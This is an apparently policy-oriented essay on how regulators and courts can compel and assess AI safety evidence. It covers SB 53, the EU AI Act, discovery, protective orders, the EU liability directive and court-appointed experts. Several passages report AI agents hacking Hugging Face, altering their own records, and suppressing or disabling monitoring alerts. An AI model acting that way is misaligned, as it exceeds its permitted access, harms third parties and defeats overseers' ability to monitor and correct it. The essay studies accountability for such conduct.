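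The Code of Practice adds detail for companies that sign it. They agree to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and to use independent external evaluators. Exceptions include models similar to one already shown to be safe. A company that searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator may also go ahead without one, but it must take the extra uncertainty into account. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators often get poor access and little time, so a company's failure to find one may be partly due to the terms it offered. The Code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign it in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

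| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Main public documents | Safety framework, report with each new model | Much the same | Summary of training content, with some safety summaries under the Code |
| Documents for the government | Summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | The same, plus an ownership statement | Technical documentation on request, risk reports under the Code |
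| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Can the regulator test the model? | The Act gives no such power | The Act gives no such power | Yes, including through appointed experts |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European Commission can fine a developer 3% of its annual revenue for refusing to give access or for giving a misleading answer to a request for information. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion if it earned revenue for a full year at its July–September rate. The possible fine makes the Commission's requests much harder to ignore, but what the Commission learns is largely confidential, so a critic may benefit from a good evaluation without seeing the evidence.

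*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while the government checks their claims. The first big test of California's law showed how much it could miss, and the report says the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

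### An incident that nobody had to report

The Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger SB 53's reporting duty, as Goyal and colleagues point out. The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, which in practice means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
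- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe

The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the deception category could apply. That category excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI's test was designed to bring out hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so someone could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, especially since agents had altered some of their own records. But they would still have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California concluded the incident didn't meet the threshold.

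Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have approved his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required a yearly independent audit. It would also have required developers to report when a model acted autonomously in ways its user hadn't requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

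OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Under the proposal, the law would cover models during training and evaluation, and developers would have to monitor them for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This would cover the Hugging Face break-in. It might not cover an agent that only compromised OpenAI's own systems, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against that.

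The duty to monitor is the best part of the proposal. SB 53's reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't monitor for incidents will have fewer to report.

The EU Act also has a gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Most of the agents in the break-in ran on such a model. Signatories to the Code agree to manage risks throughout a model's development, but a developer could dispute how far the Commission's legal powers extend to an unreleased model.

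### California's subpoena and lawsuit

The attorney general can investigate under other laws. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a demand for evidence about incidents involving OpenAI's models. A subpoena is legally binding but doesn't guarantee a useful answer. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint, in which the state says OpenAI had so far produced "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

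If that is accurate, the state had obtained less information about the agents' behaviour than METR and Redwood's investigators had, who received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts by invitation. But the state sued only 47 days after serving the September subpoena, and companies often take months to produce large amounts of evidence. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. Its spokesman also said that the suit singled out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

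*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the necessary safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face break-in one of "80 known incidents". According to Xinhua, the penalty for unfair competition is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than a single maximum penalty under SB 53. Courts sometimes count every person misled as a separate violation, which could make the total far larger.

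The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes to the company's practices. The state can now use the court's procedures to get documents, which is a more immediate benefit of the suit for anyone interested in the evidence.

Boone mentions another disclosure in the complaint that may matter for SB 53. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This comes closer to the law's deception category than the break-in does, because the agents were doing ordinary work rather than taking a test. The state would need the records to find out whether the agents had deceived anyone and how serious the risk was.

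### Federal proposals

Congress has passed no equivalent law, but members have put forward three major proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

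The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

At present a developer can release a model unless someone finds a reason to stop it. Under the MONITOR Act's approach, the developer would need approval first, so missing or inconclusive evidence would delay the release. Whether this works depends on the regulator's expertise, because an agency that can't judge the evidence may approve whatever it receives.

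### How discovery works

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other during a stage called discovery. Suppose an AI agent gets into a hospital's computers and deletes patient records, and the hospital sues the agent's developer.

The hospital must first file a claim that the law recognises, and the developer will probably ask the judge to dismiss it. If the judge allows the case to proceed, the hospital's lawyers can send written questions, request documents and question employees under oath. Under the federal rules, the developer normally has 30 days to respond to a request for documents. State courts have their own rules, but the process is similar. The hospital can also subpoena outsiders who hold evidence, such as an auditor.

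The developer must keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. A company may retire an AI model within months, so the hospital's lawyers should write to the developer immediately and name the checkpoint, logs and test software they want it to preserve.

The developer will object to some requests as irrelevant, too expensive or too sensitive. A judge then decides which requests are proportionate. Under the federal rules, the judge must consider how important the evidence is, what it would cost to provide, the parties' resources and their relative access to the information. Relative access favours an outsider suing an AI company, because the company holds almost all the evidence.

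The judge issues a protective order to deal with secrets. It usually sorts material by sensitivity, and the most sensitive material may be open only to outside lawyers and approved experts. The hospital must name its experts in advance, and the developer can object, for instance because one advises a competitor. The experts may use what they learn only for this case.

Source code gets extra protection. Under the model order that federal courts in northern California use for cases about patents and trade secrets, the company puts the code on a secured computer with no internet connection, in a locked room. The experts can search and read the code but can't copy it, and the company can watch them to make sure they don't. The experts may ask for printouts of limited sections that they need for a report or court filing. The company keeps a record of who visited.

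The experts then write their report, and the developer's lawyers can question them about it. Parts of the report may stay sealed. If the developer disobeys a disclosure order, the judge can fine it, treat a disputed fact as proved, or in an extreme case decide the whole lawsuit against it.

Courts have already used these procedures against an AI developer. In the copyright litigation brought by The New York Times and others, OpenAI set up controlled machines where the plaintiffs' experts could search its training data. In November 2024, the plaintiffs reported that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of their search results, forcing them to redo days of work. OpenAI disputed their account. An expert working on an opponent's computer should therefore agree in advance on backups and on who may change the machine.

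In the same litigation, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, randomly sampled from a much larger archive and with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026. A safety auditor who found no cases of a particular failure in a sample like that could support a claim that the failure occurs in fewer than about 1 in 6.7 million conversations. No outside tester could afford 20 million queries. But the protective order limits use of the conversations to the copyright dispute, so the plaintiffs can't share them with a safety researcher.

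### Three cases about secret software

Criminal defendants have been contesting secret software for much longer than AI critics have. They faced prosecutors who relied on a machine or program whose maker was often not a party to the case.

In *State v. Chun*, people charged with drunk driving wanted to examine the source code of the Alcotest 7110, a device that New Jersey police used to measure alcohol on drivers' breath. The manufacturer, Draeger, resisted at first, but later joined the proceedings and made the code available under protective conditions. Each side had its own software company analyse it.

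The defendants' company ran an automatic checking tool, which flagged about 19,400 possible errors, and criticised the code for not following industry standards. Draeger's company found that the device could still give reliable results. Most of the flagged errors turned out not to matter, but one, a fault in the way the program stored data, could produce a wrong reading when a driver's first two breath samples disagreed and the police took a third.

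In 2008 the New Jersey Supreme Court held that the device was reliable enough to use, subject to conditions including a correction for the affected results and a change to the software. The drivers failed to have the device excluded, but their experts' access led to a fault being fixed in evidence that police were using across the state.

In *United States v. Johnson*, a federal gun case in New York, the city's medical examiner had used its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool, to estimate how likely a DNA mixture was to include Kevin Johnson's. His lawyers asked for the source code. The laboratory had successfully resisted such requests in other cases for years, but in 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ordered it to provide the code under a protective order.

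The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program sometimes dropped part of the DNA data from its calculation. The laboratory had not disclosed this function when it described the method. It maintained that the change didn't affect the method's reliability. In October 2017 Caproni lifted the protective order at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which published the code.

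Other researchers could then measure the effect. Matthews and colleagues (2019), in *The Right to Confront Your Accusers*, ran the program on 439 samples from the laboratory's own validation study. The hidden function dropped data in 104 of them (23.7%) and skewed results towards including people whose DNA was not in the sample. By then the laboratory had used the program in more than 1,300 criminal cases.

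Adams found the function in the sealed review, but independent researchers had to test it openly, after publication, to show how often it mattered. A protective order that never expires can keep other people affected by the same fault from learning about it.

In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a commercial program that estimates whether a person contributed to a mixed DNA sample. The defence wanted the source code so that its experts could challenge the program before trial. TrueAllele's maker, Cybergenetics, offered a supervised inspection on strict terms, including liability of $1 million if the code leaked. The company's founder also argued that reading the program's 170,000 lines would be pointless. At ten lines an hour, it would take one person about eight and a half years.

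The trial judge sided with the prosecution, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2021. It ordered access to the code and to related documents, such as testing records, bug reports and change logs, under a suitable protective order. The court held that defendants can't properly challenge whether a program implements its scientific method unless someone independent of the maker can examine the program. The court ruled only on access, not on whether TrueAllele works.

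The court listed what a judge should consider in later cases. The defence must have a rational basis for its request, which expert testimony can support, and must specify what it wants. The judge must also consider how to protect the company's secrets. These conditions are reasonable, but a defendant may need to pay an expert before learning whether there is anything to find.

### Reading code when the behaviour is in the weights

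A language model differs from other software because its behaviour depends mostly on billions of weights, which no one can read as instructions. The program that runs the model can be a few hundred lines long, and it would look much the same for a safe model and a dangerous one. An expert who received only the source code, as Adams did, would learn very little about what the model might do.

Code review is still useful for the ordinary software around the model, including the programs that run tests, score answers, filter outputs and raise alarms. Many disputes about safety evidence concern these programs. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on a scoring rule that someone could examine without seeing any weights.

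| Disputed point | What to request | How much reading can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company run and score its tests as it says? | Test software, scoring rules, complete transcripts | Most of it |
| Did its monitoring cover every place the model ran? | Monitoring code, alarm logs, staff messages about alarms | Most of it, if the logs are complete |
| Was the tested version the one in use? | Change logs and dated file hashes | Most of it, if the records are genuine |
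| Did training reward the bad behaviour? | Reward rules, training data, several checkpoints | Some of it. The experts may need to run experiments |
| Would the model do this again? | A working copy of the right checkpoint, with compute | Very little. The experts have to run it |

For the last two rows, experts need a working model and enough computing power in the locked room, which the standard order for source code doesn't provide. Lawyers should ask the court for the particular functions their experts need, such as viewing raw reasoning text or switching off filters, and for the right to run new tests after seeing the first results. If the company has already deleted the checkpoint, its transcripts may be the only evidence left.

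In *Johnson*, the laboratory had described one version of its method and used another, and nobody could have discovered this from the published description. A developer may similarly test one checkpoint and release a later one. An outsider could find this out from the change log in an afternoon, so the log is a better first request than the weights.

### Shifting the burden of proof

Even with full access, an injured person may not be able to afford the analysis. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, addresses this by changing what the person has to prove. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It excludes free open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

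Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can take two medicines together. It says yes, and she suffers kidney damage. Ordinarily she must prove that the chatbot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

Under Article 9, she first presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. A saved copy of the conversation and her medical records might be enough. The court can then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of medical advice and complaints from other users. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, if the cost and effort are reasonable.

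Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the developer doesn't disclose the evidence, so the developer can't benefit from hiding a damaging test. The same presumption applies if the woman shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

The developer might comply by handing over thousands of transcripts that she has no means of analysing. Article 10 also helps her if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. She then has to show only that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and the court must presume it. This can make a large difference in a country such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be fully convinced of a fact. The developer may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

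Shifting the burden of proof can make up for unequal expertise because it changes who loses when nobody does the analysis. Suppose the case depends on whether the chatbot gives dangerous answers about medicines more often than once in 10,000 conversations. Showing that it doesn't would take 30,000 tests without a dangerous answer, which at $5 each would cost $150,000. If the woman has to prove the defect and can't pay for testing, she loses, but if the court presumes a defect, the developer loses unless it produces convincing evidence. The developer already has the model, the computers and the staff, and it may have run the tests before release.

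She still needs some evidence, and probably a lawyer and a doctor, but she doesn't need an expert who can match the developer's engineers on every point. Developers also have a reason to keep clear records, because a company that can't explain its own model will find the presumption hard to rebut.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, although a consumer organisation may be able to sue on their behalf. Claims can cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that the claimant doesn't use professionally. Hugging Face couldn't have used the directive because it is a company. A regulator or campaign group also can't use it to check a model before anyone gets hurt.

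Developers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed that defence. They will probably use this defence often, because the science of testing AI is immature. A dated warning from an outside researcher could defeat it by showing that somebody had found the problem with the knowledge available.

### Secrecy, cost and volume

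Companies most often object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. The DNA cases suggest that a well-designed protective order is usually a better answer than refusing access. A leak could do more harm in AI cases, because a copy of the weights would give a rival the whole product and a biological test could help a criminal. These risks are good reasons to keep the model on the developer's machines and restrict who may use it, but they don't justify withholding a scoring rule or a log of ignored alarms from a court.

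Protective orders, on the other hand, may hide too much from everyone else. A judge can reduce this problem by requiring a public version of the expert's main findings and setting a date to reconsider what should remain sealed. Caproni decided to release the DNA code only about a year after the first review, and by then the laboratory had already replaced the program.

The cost of suing is harder to address. A frontier developer's lawyers can contest every request, and litigation can take years. *Chun* took more than two years from the start of the special proceedings to a final ruling, longer than many AI models stay in use. The person suing may run out of money before the first inspection. A judge can limit early discovery to the few records most likely to decide the case, or make the company pay for part of the review. Neither measure helps the person suing find a qualified expert who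 doesn't work for the developer or hope to work there.

A company can also hand over more documents than its opponent can read. In practice, an expert starts with a specific question and searches for the relevant parts, as an accountant does with a company's books. When Cybergenetics used the length of its code to argue against disclosure, it wrongly assumed that an expert has to read every line. Random sampling and AI readers can also help, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation. The court should order the developer to provide an index and searchable files. Otherwise, the developer may technically comply by handing over a million scanned pages from which the other side can learn almost nothing.

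Compulsory disclosure can have the worse side effect of discouraging companies from gathering evidence. If written warnings become evidence in lawsuits, managers may tell staff to write less down, and a company may avoid tests whose results it would rather not know. SB 53 adds to this risk because its reporting duty starts only when a company discovers an incident. Legislators can counter the risk by requiring companies to run certain tests and keep the records, as OpenAI's proposed monitoring duty would partly do. A legal presumption against companies that can't produce these records would then leave them worse off for having no results than for having bad ones.

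## Neutral experts appointed by a court

Compulsory disclosure gives the weaker side evidence, but the judge still has to understand it. Normally each side hires its own expert to explain it. A developer might hire a professor who has spent three months running tests with a team of ten, while its opponent can afford a consultant for only two weeks. The judge then hears two confident but incompatible accounts of the same results.

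*Court-Appointed Expert Panels* (Reisinger, 1998) distinguishes the problem that hired experts may bend the science to suit whoever pays them from the problem that a judge without scientific training has to decide whether their methods are sound enough for a jury to hear their testimony. US federal judges have had that duty since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*. An expert who works for the court could help with both problems.

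### The instruments a judge can use

In the United States, federal judges appoint neutral experts mainly under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The judge or either party can propose an appointment. The judge asks the parties for any objections and may invite nominations. The judge can then appoint someone the parties agree on or someone else, but the expert must consent. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Willging, 1986) describes another method, in which a professional body supplies a list, each side strikes out some names and the judge picks from the rest.

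The judge explains the expert's duties in writing or at a conference that both sides can attend. The expert must tell the parties any findings. Either side can question the expert under oath in a deposition before trial and cross-examine the expert at trial. In most civil cases, the parties pay the expert in shares set by the judge. The judge decides whether to tell the jury that the court chose the expert. Both sides can still call their own experts.

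A technical adviser helps the judge understand the subject but doesn't give evidence. The safeguards in Rule 706 therefore don't apply unless the judge adds them, and some judges have not let the parties see the adviser's report. In *Reilly v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court expected such appointments to be "hen's teeth rare".

A special master takes over part of the judge's work under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A master can manage disputes about documents, hold hearings and recommend findings, which the judge reviews. When dividing the master's fee, the judge must consider what each party can afford.

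Under Part 35 of England's Civil Procedure Rules, an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the client. The court can order the parties to use a single joint expert. Each side sends the expert instructions, with a copy to the other side, and they normally share liability for the fee. In *Daniels v Walker* (2000), the Court of Appeal held that a party with a non-fanciful reason to doubt the joint report should usually be able to get further evidence.

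Concurrent evidence, which Australian courts developed and English courts also use, doesn't need a neutral expert. The parties' experts usually meet beforehand and list what they agree and disagree on. They then give evidence together while the judge leads a discussion of each disputed point.

| Instrument | A possible use in a dispute over safety evidence | Main risk for the poorer side |
|---|---|---|
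| Rule 706 expert | Report on whether a set of tests supports a stated conclusion | It may have to pay a share, and may not know what to ask the expert |
| Technical adviser | Teach the judge how an evaluation works | It may never see the advice, so it can't correct mistakes |
| Special master | Settle frequent arguments over which logs and checkpoints to hand over | Every new argument adds to the fees |
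| Single joint expert | Rerun a disputed test once for both sides | A poor report is hard to replace |
| Concurrent evidence | Find the exact point where two experts' scoring rules differ | Its own expert may have done much less work |

### Why judges seldom appoint experts

The best survey of American practice, *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993), is more than thirty years old. Cecil and Willging sent a questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges on behalf of the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency. Of the 431 who replied, 86 had appointed an expert under Rule 706, about half of them only once. But 87% of those who answered a second question thought such experts could help in some kinds of case.

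Cecil and Willging then asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare. Fifty saw them as an extraordinary step for unusual cases. Thirty-nine cited respect for the adversarial system, in which the lawyers rather than the judge find the evidence. Fourteen said it was hard to find a suitable neutral person, and fourteen said it was hard to pay one. Thirteen said judges often discovered the need too late, and eleven said judges didn't know the procedure well.

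Parties seldom ask for a neutral expert. The judge suggested it in 54 of 61 cases. A party that can't match its opponent's experts should therefore raise the idea early. Of the 45 judges who had appointed an expert only once, 13 did so because at least one side had offered no expert, usually for lack of money.

One case in the survey resembles a dispute with an AI developer, because the defendants controlled the testing. The plaintiffs claimed that the site for a new school for disabled children lay on a seismic fault. The defendants had refused access for tests that might settle the question. The judge could have ruled that the plaintiffs hadn't proved their case, but thought that unfair and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The court ordered the tests, which ruled out the danger, and the judge let construction go ahead.

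Justice Stephen Breyer made the best-known case for using court-appointed experts more often in a separate opinion in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician, blamed his lung cancer on exposure to chemicals called PCBs at work, and the Supreme Court had to decide how closely appeal courts should review a trial judge's decision to exclude his experts. Breyer agreed with the Court that appeal courts should usually defer to the trial judge. But he worried that judges, who aren't scientists, could make mistakes that drive useful products off the market or leave harmful ones on it.

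Schwarzer and Cecil, in *Management of Expert Evidence*, quote Breyer's list of remedies. It includes conferences to narrow the scientific dispute, hearings at which the court questions the experts, special masters and specially trained law clerks. Breyer also pointed to Rule 706 and to a suggestion that bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences could recommend candidates.

Many people have called for courts to appoint neutral experts, but courts have seldom done so. Cecil told CancerNetwork that in 1990 researchers at the Federal Judicial Center had found far more articles calling for court-appointed experts than examples of their use. Appointments later increased somewhat. Sidak, an economist whom Judge Richard Posner had appointed to assess damages, still described them as rare in *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (2013) and wanted courts to make more of them.

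### The breast implant panel

In the 1990s, thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone breast implants, alleging that the silicone caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama managed the federal cases before trial and had received more than 27,000 of them by October 1999. *Neutral Science Panels* (Hooper, Cecil and Willging, 2001) describes how Pointer used Rule 706 to appoint four scientists, whose testimony courts across the country could use.

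A manufacturer first suggested a panel in 1994, but Pointer thought that it would cost too much and that new research would soon make its findings outdated. Two years later the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for one. Judges in New York and Oregon were arranging their own experts, and the lawyers feared that the manufacturers would overwhelm local attorneys in one court after another. This time the manufacturers objected, but Pointer went ahead.

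A committee of six people from law, science and medicine chose the panel. The committee members sold their own shares in the twenty or so companies involved and spoke to hundreds of scientists over six months. They wanted an immunologist, an epidemiologist, a toxicologist and a rheumatologist who knew their fields well but had taken no position on implants. This ruled out anyone who had studied implants directly. Many candidates, especially the toxicologists, had worked for the manufacturers.

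The committee spent over 100 hours searching databases for candidates' ties, but asking candidates to sign a form about conflicts of interest was particularly useful. One candidate reported no conflicts by telephone, then disclosed having given paid testimony for a manufacturer six months earlier and declined to sign. All four scientists who joined the panel had turned the job down at least once.

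Pointer asked the panel how far existing research gave a reliable basis for concluding that implants caused or worsened the diseases. He also asked how far other qualified people could legitimately disagree with the panel's answers. The panel was to review existing studies and do no new research. The parties sent it more than 2,000 documents, enough to fill over 35 feet of shelves.

The committee had told candidates to expect four to six hours of work a week for about a year, but the panel reported in November 1998, more than two years after its appointment. The epidemiologist found no association between implants and any of the connective tissue diseases. The toxicologist concluded that most animal data showed no effect on how often autoimmune disease occurred or how severe it was. The immunologist found many of the studies badly designed and saw no evidence of a general abnormality in the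 immune system. The rheumatologist noted that many of the complaints the women reported were common in the general population.

Lawyers for both sides questioned the panel in February 1999. Pointer made the scientists disclose their personal notes and their messages to one another, which shocked some of them. The plaintiffs' lawyers then discovered that one panel member had raised money from manufacturers for an unrelated conference. The member had disclosed $5,000 from one manufacturer but not $500 from another, which had also paid the member $750 to attend a half-day meeting. A foreign subsidiary of the second manufacturer was funding work by a statistician on the member's team, and nobody had screened the statistician.

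The plaintiffs asked Pointer to remove the member and withdraw the report. He refused, finding that the contacts had not affected the work, but he let the lawyers cross-examine the member about them. The member threatened to resign if they did, but answered every question. Pointer saw a "cultural chasm" between scientists, who judge research by what is on the page, and lawyers, who look for motives. The instructions were partly to blame, because they told panel members to report new conflicts of interest to a selection committee that no longer existed.

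The panel cost about $940,000, of which the federal courts paid $734,000 and the parties the rest. The parties also paid nearly $1.2 million for lawyers to represent the panel members. Editing videotaped testimony cost about $165,000 more, bringing the total to roughly $2.3 million, or $84 for each of the 27,000 cases. Courts can therefore justify a panel that would be too expensive for one lawsuit when thousands of lawsuits depend on the same question.

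The panel's effect is hard to separate from that of other evidence. Cases settled at about the same rate throughout the panel's work, but claims about immune and connective tissue disease lost value. Courts also cited the panel's report, along with other studies, when they excluded experts who linked implants to these diseases. One federal judge didn't let a jury hear the findings, and the jury reached the opposite conclusion and awarded $10 million. The judge later overturned the award for lack of reliable scientific evidence. An independent review published by the Institute of Medicine in 1999 was consistent with the panel's findings.

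The panel therefore seems to have got the science right, but it did little to help the plaintiffs who had asked for it. When a weaker party requests a neutral expert, the court becomes better informed and may then rule against that party.

Judge Robert Jones in Oregon used a quicker method for about 70 similar cases. He appointed four technical advisers, who finished in about four months at a total cost of about $76,000. Jones let the lawyers question the advisers briefly, then excluded the plaintiffs' scientific evidence. The advisers complained of unclear instructions, and one said that "the most difficult part was knowing the assignment". The medical professor who helped find them was the judge's first cousin, a tie that a stricter process would have avoided.

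### Applying the same tools to AI

Courts have hardly begun to use these tools on AI safety evidence, and in no well-known case from 2025 or 2026 did a neutral expert report on a developer's safety tests. Draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707, published for comment in August 2025, would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence presented without an expert, but it doesn't address neutral experts.

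The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but they would work for the regulator investigating the developer. Section 730 of California's Evidence Code gives the state's judges a power to appoint experts much like the one in Rule 706. If California's lawsuit against OpenAI stays in state court, the judge could use that power.

In a hypothetical case, criminals use an AI model to break into a water company's network, and the company sues the model's developer. Before release, the developer said the model was below its danger threshold for cyberattacks, which it defined as taking over a specific test network in at least 10% of attempts. In the developer's tests, the model failed all 20 attempts. The developer's expert calls this standard practice, but the water company's expert calls it inadequate. The judge, who is hearing the case without a jury, decides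 to appoint neutral experts under Rule 706.

The work requires knowledge of statistics, network security and elicitation. Few people have all three, so the judge looks for a statistician, a security tester from outside the AI industry and an AI evaluation researcher. Each side can strike some names from a longer list of candidates.

Candidates and their assistants sign a form disclosing any jobs, fees, shares, grants or free model credits from AI developers or from donors to AI safety groups. The form also covers close relationships, plans to seek work from a developer, and public statements about the model at issue. If the experts want an AI model to help read the transcripts, they have to name the company that made it. They report any new ties to a named court official until the case ends, because a committee could dissolve before then.

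Before writing the questions, the judge has each side set out its expert's reasoning step by step and mark which of the other side's steps it disputes, a technique that Schwarzer and Cecil recommend. Both sides accept the threshold and the scoring rule, but they disagree about the number of runs and the quality of the elicitation. The judge asks:

1. Did the 20 runs give the developer a reasonable basis for its claim when it released the model?
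2. Using tools available at that time, how often could the model take over the test network?
3. On which points could other qualified people reasonably disagree with your answers?

The judge doesn't ask the expert whether the model was "safe", which is too vague to test, or whether the developer was negligent, which is a legal question.

Under a protective order, the developer supplies the released checkpoint, the test network, its original prompts and tools, and the transcripts. The experts work on the developer's computers, but the developer's staff can't see what the experts try until the experts have reported. The checkpoint's hash matches the one in the developer's release records, which is some evidence that the experts have the right model.

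The experts plan 40 new runs, which would cost about $6,700 at the $168 a run that GPT-6.2 Astra cost in the UK institute's tests. If each of the three experts works for 200 hours at $400 an hour, their time would cost $240,000. The judge orders the developer to provide the compute and pay the experts' fees for now, and will decide each party's final share after the trial. Rule 706 permits this. Without the order, the water company might have to abandon the question.

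The first question takes only arithmetic. If the model's true success rate had been exactly 10%, the chance of 20 failures in a row would have been

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

A model at the threshold would therefore have passed this test about one time in eight. The developer would have needed 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%. All three experts conclude that the 20 runs alone didn't support the developer's claim.

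They disagree on the second question. The model succeeds in 12 of the 40 new runs, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 47%, well above the 10% threshold. But the security tester points out that five of the successes relied on a password left in the test network by mistake. If those five count as failures, the success count drops to 7 of 40 and the interval is about 7% to 33%, so the true rate could be below the threshold. The report gives both calculations and names the dissenting expert.

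In cross-examination, the developer's lawyer asks whether the experts chose their prompts based on what they knew about the real attack. The water company's lawyer asks the dissenter how often real company networks contain forgotten passwords. Both are good questions, and the judge will have to weigh the answers, but the dispute has narrowed from whether the testing was adequate to whether five runs should count.

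### Who counts as neutral

The evaluation researcher would be the hardest of the three experts to find. In September 2026, Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluation groups too close to the leading AI companies. Critics had also criticized people at METR for their ties to effective altruism. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR, which gave METR useful experience but also a connection to a company it evaluates. AI companies and safety officials replied that the research community had always been small and that people from frontier companies were well suited to evaluating models.

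Some of the suggested alternatives also have problems. Elon Musk proposed that American and Chinese companies could review each other's models, but competitors have a reason to find fault. A former adviser to President Trump suggested the celebrated programmer John Carmack, who founded an AI company, Keen Technologies, in 2022, so he too has had a business interest in the field.

Lawyers in the breast implant litigation had the same argument. The plaintiffs' side argued that companies now funded so much research that looking for unbiased scientists was fruitless. Pointer replied that accepting this view would exclude many academics, perhaps including the best qualified. He was right that a standard almost nobody can meet is useless, but a court still has to decide which ties to companies matter most.

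A financial stake in the outcome should normally disqualify a candidate. That includes a salary or shares from the developer, a job offer from a rival, and a grant that depends on finding AI dangerous. A general opinion about AI risk normally should not disqualify anyone, because most people who know the subject have one. The breast implant committee accepted Betty Diamond, an immunologist who had helped draft a proposed professional statement on implants, because the draft seemed to take no position on whether they caused disease. By the same reasoning, a court could appoint someone who worries about advanced AI in general, but not someone who has already said that this developer's tests were worthless.

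The committee also chose people from neighbouring fields. One member of its panel knew the research on breast cancer but had not reviewed the studies on implants. A court could find a statistician or a security tester for an AI case in the same way. Neutral experts in elicitation are harder to find, because people learn it by working with frontier models, often inside a developer or with its free credits. For that role, a court may have to accept someone with past ties, disclose those ties to both sides and make sure that the other panel members don't have the same ones.

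### Whether judges defer too much

A judge who appoints an expert because the evidence is hard to understand may also struggle to notice the expert's mistakes. Cecil and Willging asked judges whether the disputed issue had been resolved consistently with the expert's advice, and only 2 of the 58 responses were no. One judge who used such experts in asbestos trials reported that in 13 of 16 cases, juries had agreed with them about whether disease was present.

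Judges and juries may agree with an expert because the expert is right, so this doesn't prove that they defer blindly. Judges also tend to appoint experts when they have little other credible evidence, so the expert's view is bound to matter. Twenty-one of the judges whose outcome was consistent with the expert's opinion said that the opinion was not the only factor, or not the main one. In a laboratory experiment that Cecil and Willging cite, jurors gave no more weight to a court-appointed expert than to one hired by a party.

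Jurors may give extra weight to an expert appointed by the court. Tennessee Courts' *Rule 706* avoids this risk by generally forbidding judges to appoint experts of their own choosing on questions for a jury. Federal judges can keep the source of the appointment from the jury, or tell jurors to give the expert no extra weight.

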